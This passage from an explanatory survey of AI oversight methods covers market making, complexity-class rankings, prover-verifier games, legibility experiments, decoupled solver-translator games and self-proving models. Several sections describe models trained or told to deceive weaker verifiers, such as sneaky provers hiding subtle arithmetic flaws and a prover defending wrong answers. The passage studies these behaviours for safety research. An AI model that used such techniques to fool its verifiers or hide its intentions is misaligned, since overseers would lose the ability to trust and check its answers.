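Shah also doubted that the predictions would settle on the truth. Suppose someone flips a very large number of coins and asks how many came up heads. M and Adv can see every coin, but H sees only those that Adv reveals, and counts each of the others as half a head. If M reports the true number from the start and never changes it, Adv gets no reward. Adv can do better by revealing random coins some of the time. M then can't predict which coins H will see, so its predictions keep changing.

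Hubinger replied that such an Adv wouldn't be myopic in his sense, because its strategy works only by shaping how M learns. He wants Adv to choose the best argument for M as it currently is. Shah argued that ordinary training would reward the random strategy anyway, and he guessed that M would not converge on the truth even with unlimited data. Hubinger agreed that the scheme needs further constraints to make Adv myopic in the right way. He had suggested some, but called it "still pretty unknown" whether they would work.

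### Letting H rely on M's other predictions

To answer the objection about adding numbers, Hubinger changed the scheme so that Adv can ask M other questions and cite M's predictions in its arguments, and H can check that M makes those predictions. M then resembles the estimator in prover-estimator debate, which also gives probabilities for subclaims.

H now accepts only two kinds of argument about a sum:

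- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because M predicts x for the first half and y for the second half, and x + y = z.

When the task is to sum the list 3, 5, 2, 7, a fully trained M must get each single number right, because Adv could earn a reward by correcting a wrong answer. It must then predict 8 for the first pair, since H can add 3 and 5 and Adv would be rewarded for correcting any other prediction. In the same way, it must predict 9 for the second pair and 17 for the whole list. The reasoning works for a list of any length, and H never has to read more than one short argument.

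Hubinger then argued that the method extends to the complexity class R, which contains every problem that some computer program can solve in finite time. For each state of the program, H only has to check the next step. Adv can argue that the program will output yes because the next step leads to a certain state, and M predicts that the program will output yes from there. If M is right about every state closer to the end, it must also be right about this one. This extension also needs pointers, which are short references that let H use a text too long to read in full.

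Shah replied that H now has to trust outputs that H can't verify. Early in training, many of M's predictions are wrong, and Adv can cite a wrong one as support. H then gives feedback as if that prediction were right, which teaches M another error.

The arguments can also be circular. Adv might argue that 8 − 5 = 2 because M predicts 2 + 5 = 8, and later that 2 + 5 = 8 because M predicts 8 − 5 = 2. A person would notice the circularity in equations this short, but Shah asks the reader to imagine equations so long that H can check the rearrangement but not the result. In the sum proof, each argument refers to shorter lists, until only single numbers are left. Shah saw no guarantee that arguments about other questions would become simpler in this way.

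He noticed that iterated amplification has the same weakness. One person might answer "What is 100 + 100?" by asking a second person for 2 × 100, who then asks a third for 100 + 100. If the third person guesses 150, the other two will give the same answer. In a debate, both sides can see how the argument proceeds, so an opponent can point out a short circular argument. Another commenter added that if debaters incur a penalty each time they take a claim further, a debater who keeps making arguments that never reach anything checkable will lose.

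Hubinger replied that developers could have the system work through some of the subquestions during training instead of always trusting M's predictions. He also argued that, in theory, H should be able to insist on simpler and simpler subquestions for any claim that a computer can settle. Shah compared this to saying that people could in theory write down a perfect reward function, and didn't expect H to manage it in practice. Hubinger added that a bad argument is no longer rewarded once M learns that a later argument will change H's mind back. Shah thought it plausible that some argument would always break the circle, and both wanted to see experiments.

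Another commenter pointed out that errors accumulate. Even if M rarely gets a single addition wrong, it has probably made a mistake somewhere in a long sum, so training doesn't necessarily reward the correct total.

The proof that M must be right also assumes that Adv can profit from every wrong prediction. A real Adv can only profit from the errors it finds, which leaves room for obfuscated arguments. Suppose H accepts the argument that RSA-2048 has no prime factor in a range because M predicts none in either half. As in amplification, M can then wrongly predict "no factor" for every range. Adv could expose the error by naming a factor, but it would have to factor RSA-2048 to find one.

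Adv could still offer a primality test, but H would then have to listen to other kinds of argument, and Hubinger's proof depends on H ignoring them. Listening to them also lets Adv mislead H in new ways. In Shah's hypothetical example, Adv says it drew two numbers at random from a list of 100, got 20 and 30, and therefore estimates the list's total at about 2,500. Adv actually picked two of the largest numbers, and the total is about 1,000.

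### Ranking the schemes by complexity class

In *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), Hubinger compares these schemes by the hardest class of problems for which he could prove they work. The table adds Shah's estimate for market making without queries. Each class contains the classes above it in the table.

| Class | Problems in the class | Schemes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a human |
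| NP | Solutions checkable in polynomial time | Market making without queries to M (Shah's estimate) |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Market making with queries, amplification, recursive reward modeling |
| NEXP | Solutions checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by some program that always finishes | Market making and amplification with pointers |

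Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so a scheme may be able to do more than its row shows. He first placed amplification and recursive reward modeling in PSPACE, but moved them after finding that his proof for market making also applied to them. Irving's summary still puts both amplification and debate in PSPACE.

The rankings assume that the models are optimal. A scheme reaches a class if H has a feasible strategy that makes the optimal model's answers correct for every problem in the class. H doesn't have to be able to confirm any particular answer, and the result doesn't apply to models that fall short of the optimum. Without the assumption of optimality, debate drops from PSPACE to MA, so a high position in the table doesn't show that a scheme resists obfuscated arguments. Market making rises from NP to EXP and then to R as H relies more on predictions and texts that H hasn't checked.

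One commenter went further and argued that since no physical machine can efficiently solve problems outside P, safety arguments about optimal models have no bearing on the models people can build. Hubinger regards his proofs as something like analogies that help compare how powerful the schemes are in theory. Shah likened them to proofs that a learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions, which he finds reassuring even when the conditions don't hold.

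People are unreliable, so Irving expects a scheme with a higher complexity class to help them more in noticing problems, other things being equal. But he suspects R is the wrong result for market making, because the proof ignores practical limits such as how much data people can provide. He has no formal model of this yet.

### A test with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version of market making on 16 language models. (They credit the original proposal to Cameron Holmes, but the AI Alignment Forum lists Evan Hubinger as its author.) In each trial, copies of one model played the market maker and the trader. The market maker gave a judgment, its reasons and a probability, and the trader wrote an argument meant to change that probability as much as possible. The trial ended when the market maker had given ten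 judgments or its last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another.

Gho and colleagues used no separate judge. They compared the accuracy of the market maker's first and last judgments, so they tested whether the arguments improved a model's own answers, not whether M can predict someone else's final belief.

The questions came from five evaluation sets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Scruples contains dilemmas from online advice forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests everyday knowledge. The other two are the commonsense and justice parts of ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. The table gives the average change in accuracy for each family of models, in percent.

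| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around these averages. Llama 70B gained 17% on TruthfulQA, while the other three Llama models gained about 1% on average. Qwen 8B gained at least 11% on every set, but gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy on four of the five. The exchange lowered accuracy in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and evaluation set, turning more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse.

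Mid-sized models tended to gain the most. Gho and colleagues suggest that larger models had less room to improve and that the smallest couldn't make good use of the arguments. They also report up to 8% higher accuracy than with debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger gain over its own starting point. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the trader, because a model that gives several judgments also has more chances to reason than a model that gives only one.

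The experiment reveals little about obfuscated arguments. Every task was a choice between two options with a known answer. Gho and colleagues assumed that both copies took part in good faith and did not study adversarial behaviour, though they acknowledge that rewarding the trader for changing the prediction may lead it to argue deceptively.

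## Prover-verifier games and the 2024 legibility experiment

Unlike market making, which trains both models without using the true answer, a prover-verifier game trains the verifier on questions whose answers the developers already know. The verifier is penalized whenever it accepts a wrong answer, even if nobody can identify the flaw in the argument for it.

### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) adapts the idea of interactive proofs from complexity theory. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak but trusted verifier. In the paper's game, both are neural networks. The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover sends it a single message arguing for yes, whatever the true answer is. The players therefore cooperate when the answer is yes and compete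 when it is no.

If v is the probability that the verifier gives to yes, their losses on one question are:

- prover: −log v
- verifier: −log v if the true answer is yes, and −log(1 − v) if it is no

In one test, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus-shaped pattern, and the verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue. The verifier could see only part of the image, so it needed the prover to send a location to check. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the location of the area that looked most like one, and the verifier checked there and output "no".

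### Why the verifier has to commit first

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the question. If the prover commits first and always points to a blue plus when there is one, the verifier can learn this strategy and give yes a probability of 99% when the plus is blue and 1% when it isn't. If half the images have a blue plus, the prover's average loss is then 2.31. If the prover instead sends the same meaningless message for every image, the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss falls to 0.69. The prover therefore does best by giving no useful information, a failure Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

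Now suppose the verifier commits first to a rule of saying yes only if it finds a blue plus at the location in the message. The prover's best response is to point to a real blue plus whenever there is one, and if there isn't, no message will make the verifier say yes. If the rule had a loophole, the prover would use it and the verifier would do worse, so the verifier has a reason to choose a rule without loopholes. The result is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses a strategy knowing that the follower will respond as well as it can. Anil and colleagues proved that the players reach such an equilibrium exactly when the verifier's rule is complete and sound, provided that the verifier can use such a rule and chooses its strategy before it sees the question.

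If both players commit at the same time, a good rule is still an equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores every message, because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the verifier sees the question before it commits, it can always say yes or always say no to that question and never learn to check anything.

The order matters for obfuscation because a verifier that moves first has to withstand the best lie the prover could find, while one that moves second only has to cope with the lies the prover tells now. Ordinary training doesn't make the verifier move first, so Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation. They then tested the verifier by freezing it and either training the prover further or using an optimiser to search directly for convincing messages.

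On the image task, the verifier scored 1.0 (perfect) for resisting false claims from the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0 in both tests. Anil and colleagues add that there may still be hard-to-find false proofs that the verifier would accept.

### Completeness, soundness and Theorem 1

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models at OpenAI. Their prover solves a problem x by writing a solution z, which contains both the working and a final answer. The verifier gives the solution a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. A helpful prover h is checkable by the verifier if two conditions hold:

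- Completeness: for every problem x, the solution h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover s in a family H and every problem x, if s(x) is incorrect, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

The family H contains models with the same size, design and training as the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues limit soundness to this family because developers only need to know whether they can trust answers from such models. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the known one, even if the argument for it is flawed.

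The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it should write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. Let q be 1 if a solution fits the assigned role and 0 if it doesn't. The theory allows any reward r(v, q) that meets two requirements:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

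The first gives any solution that fits the role a higher reward than any that doesn't. The second gives the prover an incentive to be as convincing as possible.

By Theorem 1, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the players are at a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The central step of the proof concerns a verifier that gives some incorrect solution a score above zero. If the sneaky prover isn't already writing that solution, it could get a higher reward by doing so. If it is, the verifier has a loss that a better rule would avoid. Either way, one of the players could do better, so this isn't an equilibrium.

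That step requires the sneaky prover to be able to write that solution. Theorem 1 therefore assumes that H contains every deterministic function from problems to solutions. Under this assumption, the sneaky prover would find any convincing wrong solution that exists, no matter how much computation the search took. The early debate theorems had the same weakness. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models are probabilistic and cover only some of these functions, and that training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently.

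The proof also relies on the verifier having zero loss at equilibrium. This is possible if the verifier can be any function, because it could then solve each problem itself and compare the answers. A small model that needs the prover's help can't do that.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the earlier guarantee by Anil and colleagues is also fragile. The guarantee assumes that the prover uses a fixed rule for choosing its message and that the verifier uses a mixture of fixed rules. Hammond and Adam-Day relax these assumptions and construct a problem that has a valid proof method, but for which reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding one.

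### How the training works

Kirchner and colleagues used word problems from grade-school mathematics, including 100,000 synthetic ones that they generated with ChatGPT. They split the problems into two halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover. Both players were models from the GPT-4 family that had received some training on written mathematics. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
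2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a reward. An instruction tells it either to explain the solution helpfully or to introduce a subtle flaw without pointing it out. Both roles belong to the same model and come up equally often.
3. The new prover's solutions join the mixture for the next verifier. Both models then return to their original weights, so only the mixture carries over.

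The verifier in practice gives a score V(x, z) that can be any number. For a correct solution z₊ and an incorrect solution z₋ to the same problem, training lowers

−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋))

where σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. The loss is small when the correct solution scores much higher. A further term keeps the scores near zero.

The third step drives progress because a trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes training data for the next verifier, and the sneaky prover then has to find a new trick.

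The prover's reward depends on how a solution compares with others to the same problem. The prover writes a batch of solutions, and the system subtracts the batch's average score from each score. A solution that is no better than average earns −1. A solution above the average earns the difference if it fits the role and loses the difference if it doesn't. Here is an invented batch of four solutions with an average score of 1:

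| Final answer | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Incorrect | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −2 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct third solution gets a lower reward than the incorrect second one, which breaks the first requirement of Theorem 1. Kirchner and colleagues wanted to put convincingness first, and they found that doing so helped training converge.

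They also tried a reward that follows the theorem more closely. It equals the verifier's score if the solution fits the prover's role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. With this reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell from the first round to the third, and rose again only from the fifth.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had quickly developed different writing styles. If nearly all solutions in one style are wrong, the verifier can do well by recognising the style, without learning much about mathematics. With this reward, a very small model could indeed tell the two roles apart throughout training. With the reward in the table, it could do so almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but only about as well as chance in the last.

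### What people could check in 45 seconds

To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues gave solutions to 75 contractors and collected 15,983 judgments. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the prover.

Training the prover only for correct answers made its solutions harder to check. The prover began to solve each problem several ways within one solution, and its writing later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking those from less heavily trained models. The effect was strongest on problems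 the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

As the rounds of the prover-verifier game went on, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and more often correct. The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as training for correctness alone produced, and this shortfall is the legibility tax.

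The prover was trained to be clear only to a small model, so this transfer to human readers is the most encouraging result of the experiment. But the incorrect solutions in this study came from the helpful prover and the comparison models, not from a sneaky prover, so the study shows that people became better at telling correct solutions from unintentional mistakes.

The only evidence on deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution. They correctly identified a fairly large share of the sneaky solutions, but this share fell in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw solutions from the earliest rounds first and worked through the rest over a month. Practice should have made them better over that time, so the decline might understate how much harder the solutions became to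 judge. But boredom or fatigue could instead have caused the whole decline.

### How much weaker the verifier can be

The training worked only for some size differences between the two models. Kirchner and colleagues measured size by the computation used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
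| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Stable training, with helpful provers that improve over the rounds |
| Equal | Strong provers and poor legibility, with verifiers that don't become harder to fool |

A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions. In one example, its prover filled a solution with sentences about introducing "useful notations" and then got the sums wrong. When the prover and verifier are the same size, the sneaky prover may more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues find these explanations plausible but can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both cases.

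The failure at 1/10,000 is a concern for supervision because the verifier stands in for a person. The same training may not help if a future system is further ahead of people than the prover was ahead of the verifier in the runs that worked. We can't say where people would fall in the table, since there is no obvious way to express a person's ability as a share of a model's compute.

### Later verifiers are harder to fool

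During the usual training, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to find incorrect solutions that scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. This could have been a side effect of using one model for both roles, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers that only tried to fool the verifier. One used the reward in the table, another used the reward that follows the theorem more closely, and a third used a reward for high scores alone.

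These attackers generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with 1/100 of the prover's compute. Two of the three attacks kept succeeding until the fifth round against verifiers with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute.

The verifiers also became better at choosing between solutions. Kirchner and colleagues took equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to a problem and checked whether the verifier gave its highest score to a correct one. Later verifiers did so more often. The test is demanding when there are many solutions, because a verifier fails if it scores even one incorrect solution above all the correct ones.

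"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" also tested training without separate helpful and sneaky roles. A single prover was rewarded for high scores, and its incorrect solutions went into the training data for the next verifier. The verifiers still became more robust in most cases, but people did not become noticeably better at judging the solutions. This comparison comes from the same flawed pilot, so it is only weak evidence that legibility for people depends on having both roles.

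### Rejecting a solution without locating its flaw

In recursive debate, an honest debater who knows that an answer is false still has to say which step is wrong. Nobody has to find that step in a prover-verifier game, because the known correct answer is used during training to show that the solution is wrong, and the verifier learns to give similar solutions a low score.

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 engineering calculations of 1,024 steps each. Half are correct, and half contain one wrong step. If the verifier can't tell the two kinds apart, it does best by giving each calculation a 50% chance of being correct. If a liar writes another flawed calculation of this kind, it will also score 50%. Users who accept only solutions that score above 90% will reject it, even though the verifier still can't find the wrong step.

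The correct calculations fail too, so the helpful prover has to find another way to show that its answer is right. If the same result follows from a ten-step argument that the verifier can check, the helpful prover earns a higher score by using it. Training therefore pushes the prover towards arguments that a dishonest prover can't imitate. In the RSA-2048 example, the prover would learn to offer a primality test instead of a list of ranges that supposedly contain no factors.

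The sneaky prover is essential to training the verifier. If the training data came only from an honest prover whose long calculations were right 95% of the time, the verifier would learn to score all long calculations at about 95%, including a sneaky prover's. The sneaky prover adds false solutions in any style that the verifier scores too highly, which lowers the score for that style.

This default rule protects soundness but reduces completeness. A correct answer gets a low score if every argument for it resembles one a liar could write. Some correct answers may have no written argument at all. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't justify in words.

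A verifier that doesn't have to explain its decisions can also reject solutions for bad reasons. It may have learned to recognize the style dishonest provers write in, as happened in the failed runs with the other reward. It would then do well against the provers it trained with but accept false solutions from a dishonest prover that copied the helpful prover's style. In a debate, the judge would at least see which step the opponent objected to.

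### Were the late sneaky solutions obfuscated?

The sneaky prover's first successful solutions were often absurd. One answered a question about lemonade sales by speculating that the seller's relatives had put pressure on him. Later solutions were much more careful. One from the fourth round answers a problem in which two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost equally, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution adds up the areas correctly, and its only mistake is to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three and charges each person $100 instead of $75.

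Kirchner and colleagues measured the change by asking GPT-4 to rate small portions of each solution. The average rating of incorrect solutions rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. The sneaky prover had learned to write solutions that, like obfuscated arguments, were mostly sound, with an error confined to one place.

But GPT-4 could still find the error, so these solutions weren't obfuscated in the strict sense. They were short enough for a reader to check every step. The individual steps were also easy, such as 1,150 ÷ 400, which anyone can check with a calculator, unlike the statements A, B and C in the formal-logic construction, which nobody there could settle. The sneaky prover was also told to insert a flaw, so it could presumably have said where the flaw was.

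The 45-second limit made errors hard for people to find, but more time or a calculator would have solved that. Given only a reward for fooling the verifier and an instruction to be subtle, the sneaky prover moved from many obvious errors to a few well-hidden ones, which is a step toward obfuscated arguments. We don't know whether it would go on to long arguments with unsettled steps if the problems allowed them, or whether the verifier would then learn to distrust all long arguments.

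### What the game can't yet do

The verifier reads the entire solution, so the prover can only use arguments that are short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano found the same limit for debates between realistic debaters. Kirchner and colleagues compare their setup to NP. Hammond and Adam-Day calculate that a verifier who can question one prover over many rounds could in theory handle problems in PSPACE, as in debate. But if each question reveals only one part of a long argument, obfuscated arguments become a problem again. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest a version in which the prover alternates between arguing that an answer is true and that it is false, which they compare to market making.

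The need for known answers is a more serious limit, because the verifier learns to reject solutions with hidden flaws only from solutions labelled as wrong. On a question that nobody can answer, a convincing false solution would enter the data with no label or the wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many subjects with known answers would also produce legible solutions in other subjects, but they tested only one dataset, whose problems are easy and have fairly standard solutions.

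Soundness is also a claim about every prover in the family, but the experiment tried only three kinds of attack. Kirchner and colleagues say that these were far from complete and that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible attack. A failed attack shows only that one method didn't find a convincing lie in 8,000 steps of training. A prover with more computation, or one that learned to lie differently, might succeed.

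### Replications and related tests since 2024

The closest replication is in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), which used it as a baseline for a new method that separates solving from explaining. Kim and Lee used two open models, Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They changed several details of the training, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer so that it could avoid that answer more easily.

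As in the original experiment, the helpful prover's accuracy began to decline partway through a round. In the fourth round, the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. The helpful prover finished at 22.3% accuracy, compared with 9.6% for the untrained model and 57.0% for one trained only to be correct.

By that measure, the replication kept only about a quarter of the gain from training for correctness, while the original kept about half. The verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, so the two models may have been too similar in size for the method to work well. Kim and Lee didn't test legibility with people, so the evidence that legibility to small models transfers to human readers still comes from the original experiment.

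In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked at whether more accurate models write reasoning that is less legible to weaker ones. They took the written reasoning of 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions and showed growing portions of it to two small models. They measured how useful the reasoning was by how often the small models could then answer correctly.

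More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and came 11th in usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and came first in usefulness. This is consistent with the finding that training for correct answers can reduce legibility, but the study compares existing models, so it can't show that training was the cause. Roytburg and colleagues built their measure from correct reasoning without an adversary, so it doesn't measure how easily a deceptive model could fool the small models.

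*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested a deceptive prover. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 was the verifier, and they debated graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. The prover knew the correct answer but was told to defend a wrong one for up to 12 rounds. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, the verifier accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance.

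The low rates are encouraging because these questions are much harder than grade-school mathematics and the verifier could reply to the prover. But the prover only followed instructions and never trained against this verifier. In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the sneaky prover became subtle only after several rounds of training against a verifier.

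## The cost of legibility and attempts to separate solving from proving

A verifier that gives a low score to every argument a liar could imitate also costs users some correct answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The verifier confirms 60 of the right answers and identifies 12 of the wrong ones. That leaves 28 answers it can't check, of which 20 are right and 8 are wrong. If users accept these 28, they get 80 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If they reject them, they get 60 right answers and no wrong ones. Rejecting them is better if accepting a wrong answer does more than two and a half times as much harm as losing a right one, which is probably true of hospital software.

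The proportions also change once a model trains against the rule. If users accept whatever the verifier can't check, the model may get all 20 wrong answers accepted by making their arguments uncheckable. If users reject it, the model may recover some of the lost answers by giving checkable arguments. Li and colleagues accept a similar loss in their debate protocol, whose rules may reject a correct decomposition that is hard to verify as long as they accept most obviously valid ones.

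### How large the tax is

The legibility tax is the loss of correct answers that the model no longer finds because training rewarded checkable writing. It differs from rejection, which withholds correct answers that the model has found. Kim and Lee put the accuracy of the helpful prover in the original 2024 experiment at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness, a tax of 20 percentage points. In their own replication, the tax was almost 35 points. Both experiments used grade-school mathematics, so we can't infer the tax in harder subjects from them.

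Part of this legibility tax may come from the experimental setup. The prover had to solve the problem and prove its answer in the same text, and a model may need long, messy working to reach the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues say their estimate may be "overly pessimistic" for this reason. They also suspect that the helpful prover lost accuracy late in each round because it shared its weights with the sneaky one. They could have stopped training the correctness model earlier, when it was less accurate but more legible, though they know of no principled way to choose that point.

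Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested training one model to solve problems and a second to turn its working into a proof. Another reason to leave the working alone was that training pressure on it might teach a model to hide its intentions.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee carried out this suggestion. They first train a solver s for correctness alone and then freeze it. A translator τ takes a problem x and the solver's solution s(x) and rewrites the solution. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer and make it convincing. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and has to produce a convincing argument for a different one. The verifier v scores each translation between 0 and 1.

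Besides completeness and soundness, the game requires faithfulness, which means that τ(s(x)) gives the same final answer as s(x) for every problem. Completeness now requires v(x, τ(s(x))) = 1 whenever that answer is correct. The original game also required the prover to be right every time, but Kim and Lee drop this requirement because a real solver will get some problems wrong. They prove that the three properties hold exactly when the players are at a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. Users could then trust every answer the verifier accepts, because it would reject all the solver's mistakes.

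The proof closely follows that of the original theorem, with an added step showing that a faithful translator that changed the solver's answer could get a higher reward by leaving the answer unchanged. Like the original, it assumes that the verifier could in principle judge every answer unaided and that the liar finds every convincing lie.

When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer, just like the sneaky one. Kim and Lee adjust the reward to discourage this. If the solver is wrong and the faithful translation scores above the average for its batch, the translator loses the difference instead of earning it.

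The experiment used 16,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K-Aug. Half went to the verifier and half to the solver and translator, with 16 solver solutions for each problem. After eight rounds, the system was tested on 1,024 new problems. The solver got 57.0% right and the translations got 56.9% right, a difference of about one problem, so the legibility tax, measured by accuracy, had practically disappeared.

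Kim and Lee did not test whether people can check the translations more easily. They regret this and list experiments with human readers as future work. Their evidence for legibility is that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, which they illustrate with a few samples.

One sample suggests that a shorter solution isn't always easier to check. The problem is to find how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. The final faithful translation states the 42, works out 3 × 42 = 126, and gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The final sneaky translation contains the same two steps but gives the answer 126. To tell which answer is right, a reader has to notice that the addition is missing and do it themselves. That is easy here, but in a longer solution the omitted step could be the one with the flaw.

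### Correct answers without a short proof

Separating solving from proving doesn't help when the solver's answer is correct but its solution has no short, checkable version. This can happen when a model's answer rests only on patterns in its training data. The faithful translator has to keep the answer, but a sound verifier will give that answer a low score whatever the translator writes to support it.

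This loss wouldn't appear in the 56.9%, which counts every translation with the right final answer, whether or not the verifier would accept it. It would also be rare in this experiment, because grade-school problems have short solutions. The theorem doesn't cover this case either, because its verifier can solve every problem by itself and so doesn't need a short proof.

Decoupling still has an advantage, because a frozen solver keeps its ability to find the answer, which the ordinary game may train away. People can return to a low-scoring answer when they have more time or a stronger verifier.

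A translation can also be checkable but unfaithful. Kim and Lee measured faithfulness only by whether the translator's final answer matched the solver's, which it did in 99.8% of test cases. But they had told the translator to copy the solver's answer, so the match isn't evidence that it followed the solver's reasoning. It may have constructed a new argument for the same answer.

A valid proof establishes a mathematical result however the solver found it, so the translator's proof needn't match the solver's reasoning. A mismatch does matter if people want to know why the solver chose an answer, for example to find out whether it is pursuing a hidden aim. It also matters when people will use the solver's output, such as a program. The translator could describe a simple, correct program while the solver's actual code contains a fault. To rule this out, the verifier has to check that the proof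 is about the code that will run.

### Proofs for which people write the verifier

Interactive proofs offer firmer guarantees because the verifier follows a fixed procedure rather than one learned in training. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train what they call a self-proving model, which gives an answer and then proves to such a verifier that the answer is correct.

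Their test case was the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for which Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Claims about common divisors have short proofs. To show that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, a prover can point out that 18 divides both and that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so it can't be larger than 18. A liar who claims that the greatest common divisor is 9 would need whole-number multiples of 252 and 198 that combine to give 9. No amount of computation will find them, because every such combination is a multiple of 18. The verifier only has to multiply, divide and subtract.

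Soundness holds for every input and against every model, but completeness holds only with high probability over a random input, so a self-proving model may fail to prove a correct answer. Amit and colleagues contrast this guarantee with ordinary accuracy figures, which are averages and don't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. The model must learn to write proofs as well as answers, and users lose the correct answers it can't prove.

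Obfuscation is excluded by the assumption that the computation already has an interactive proof and that someone can write its verifier by hand. This assumption holds for arithmetic but not for judging whether a research plan is sensible, because nobody can write down a complete procedure for that.

Hammond and Adam-Day use a verifier that learns, so their method can also address tasks without a handwritten checking procedure, but its guarantee is weaker. The classical result that such a verifier can handle problems in PSPACE assumes a prover with unlimited computation, whereas a real prover has to learn its strategy and can prove only what it can compute. Training rules out obfuscation only if it reaches an equilibrium at which no prover could mislead the verifier, and Hammond and Adam-Day have shown that equilibria do not always correspond to valid proofs.

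Their verifier can only question the prover. Other work they mention gets stronger guarantees by also examining a model's internals, but that approach doesn't yet scale to the problems they study. They would particularly like to see the two approaches combined.

### Computations that consult a person

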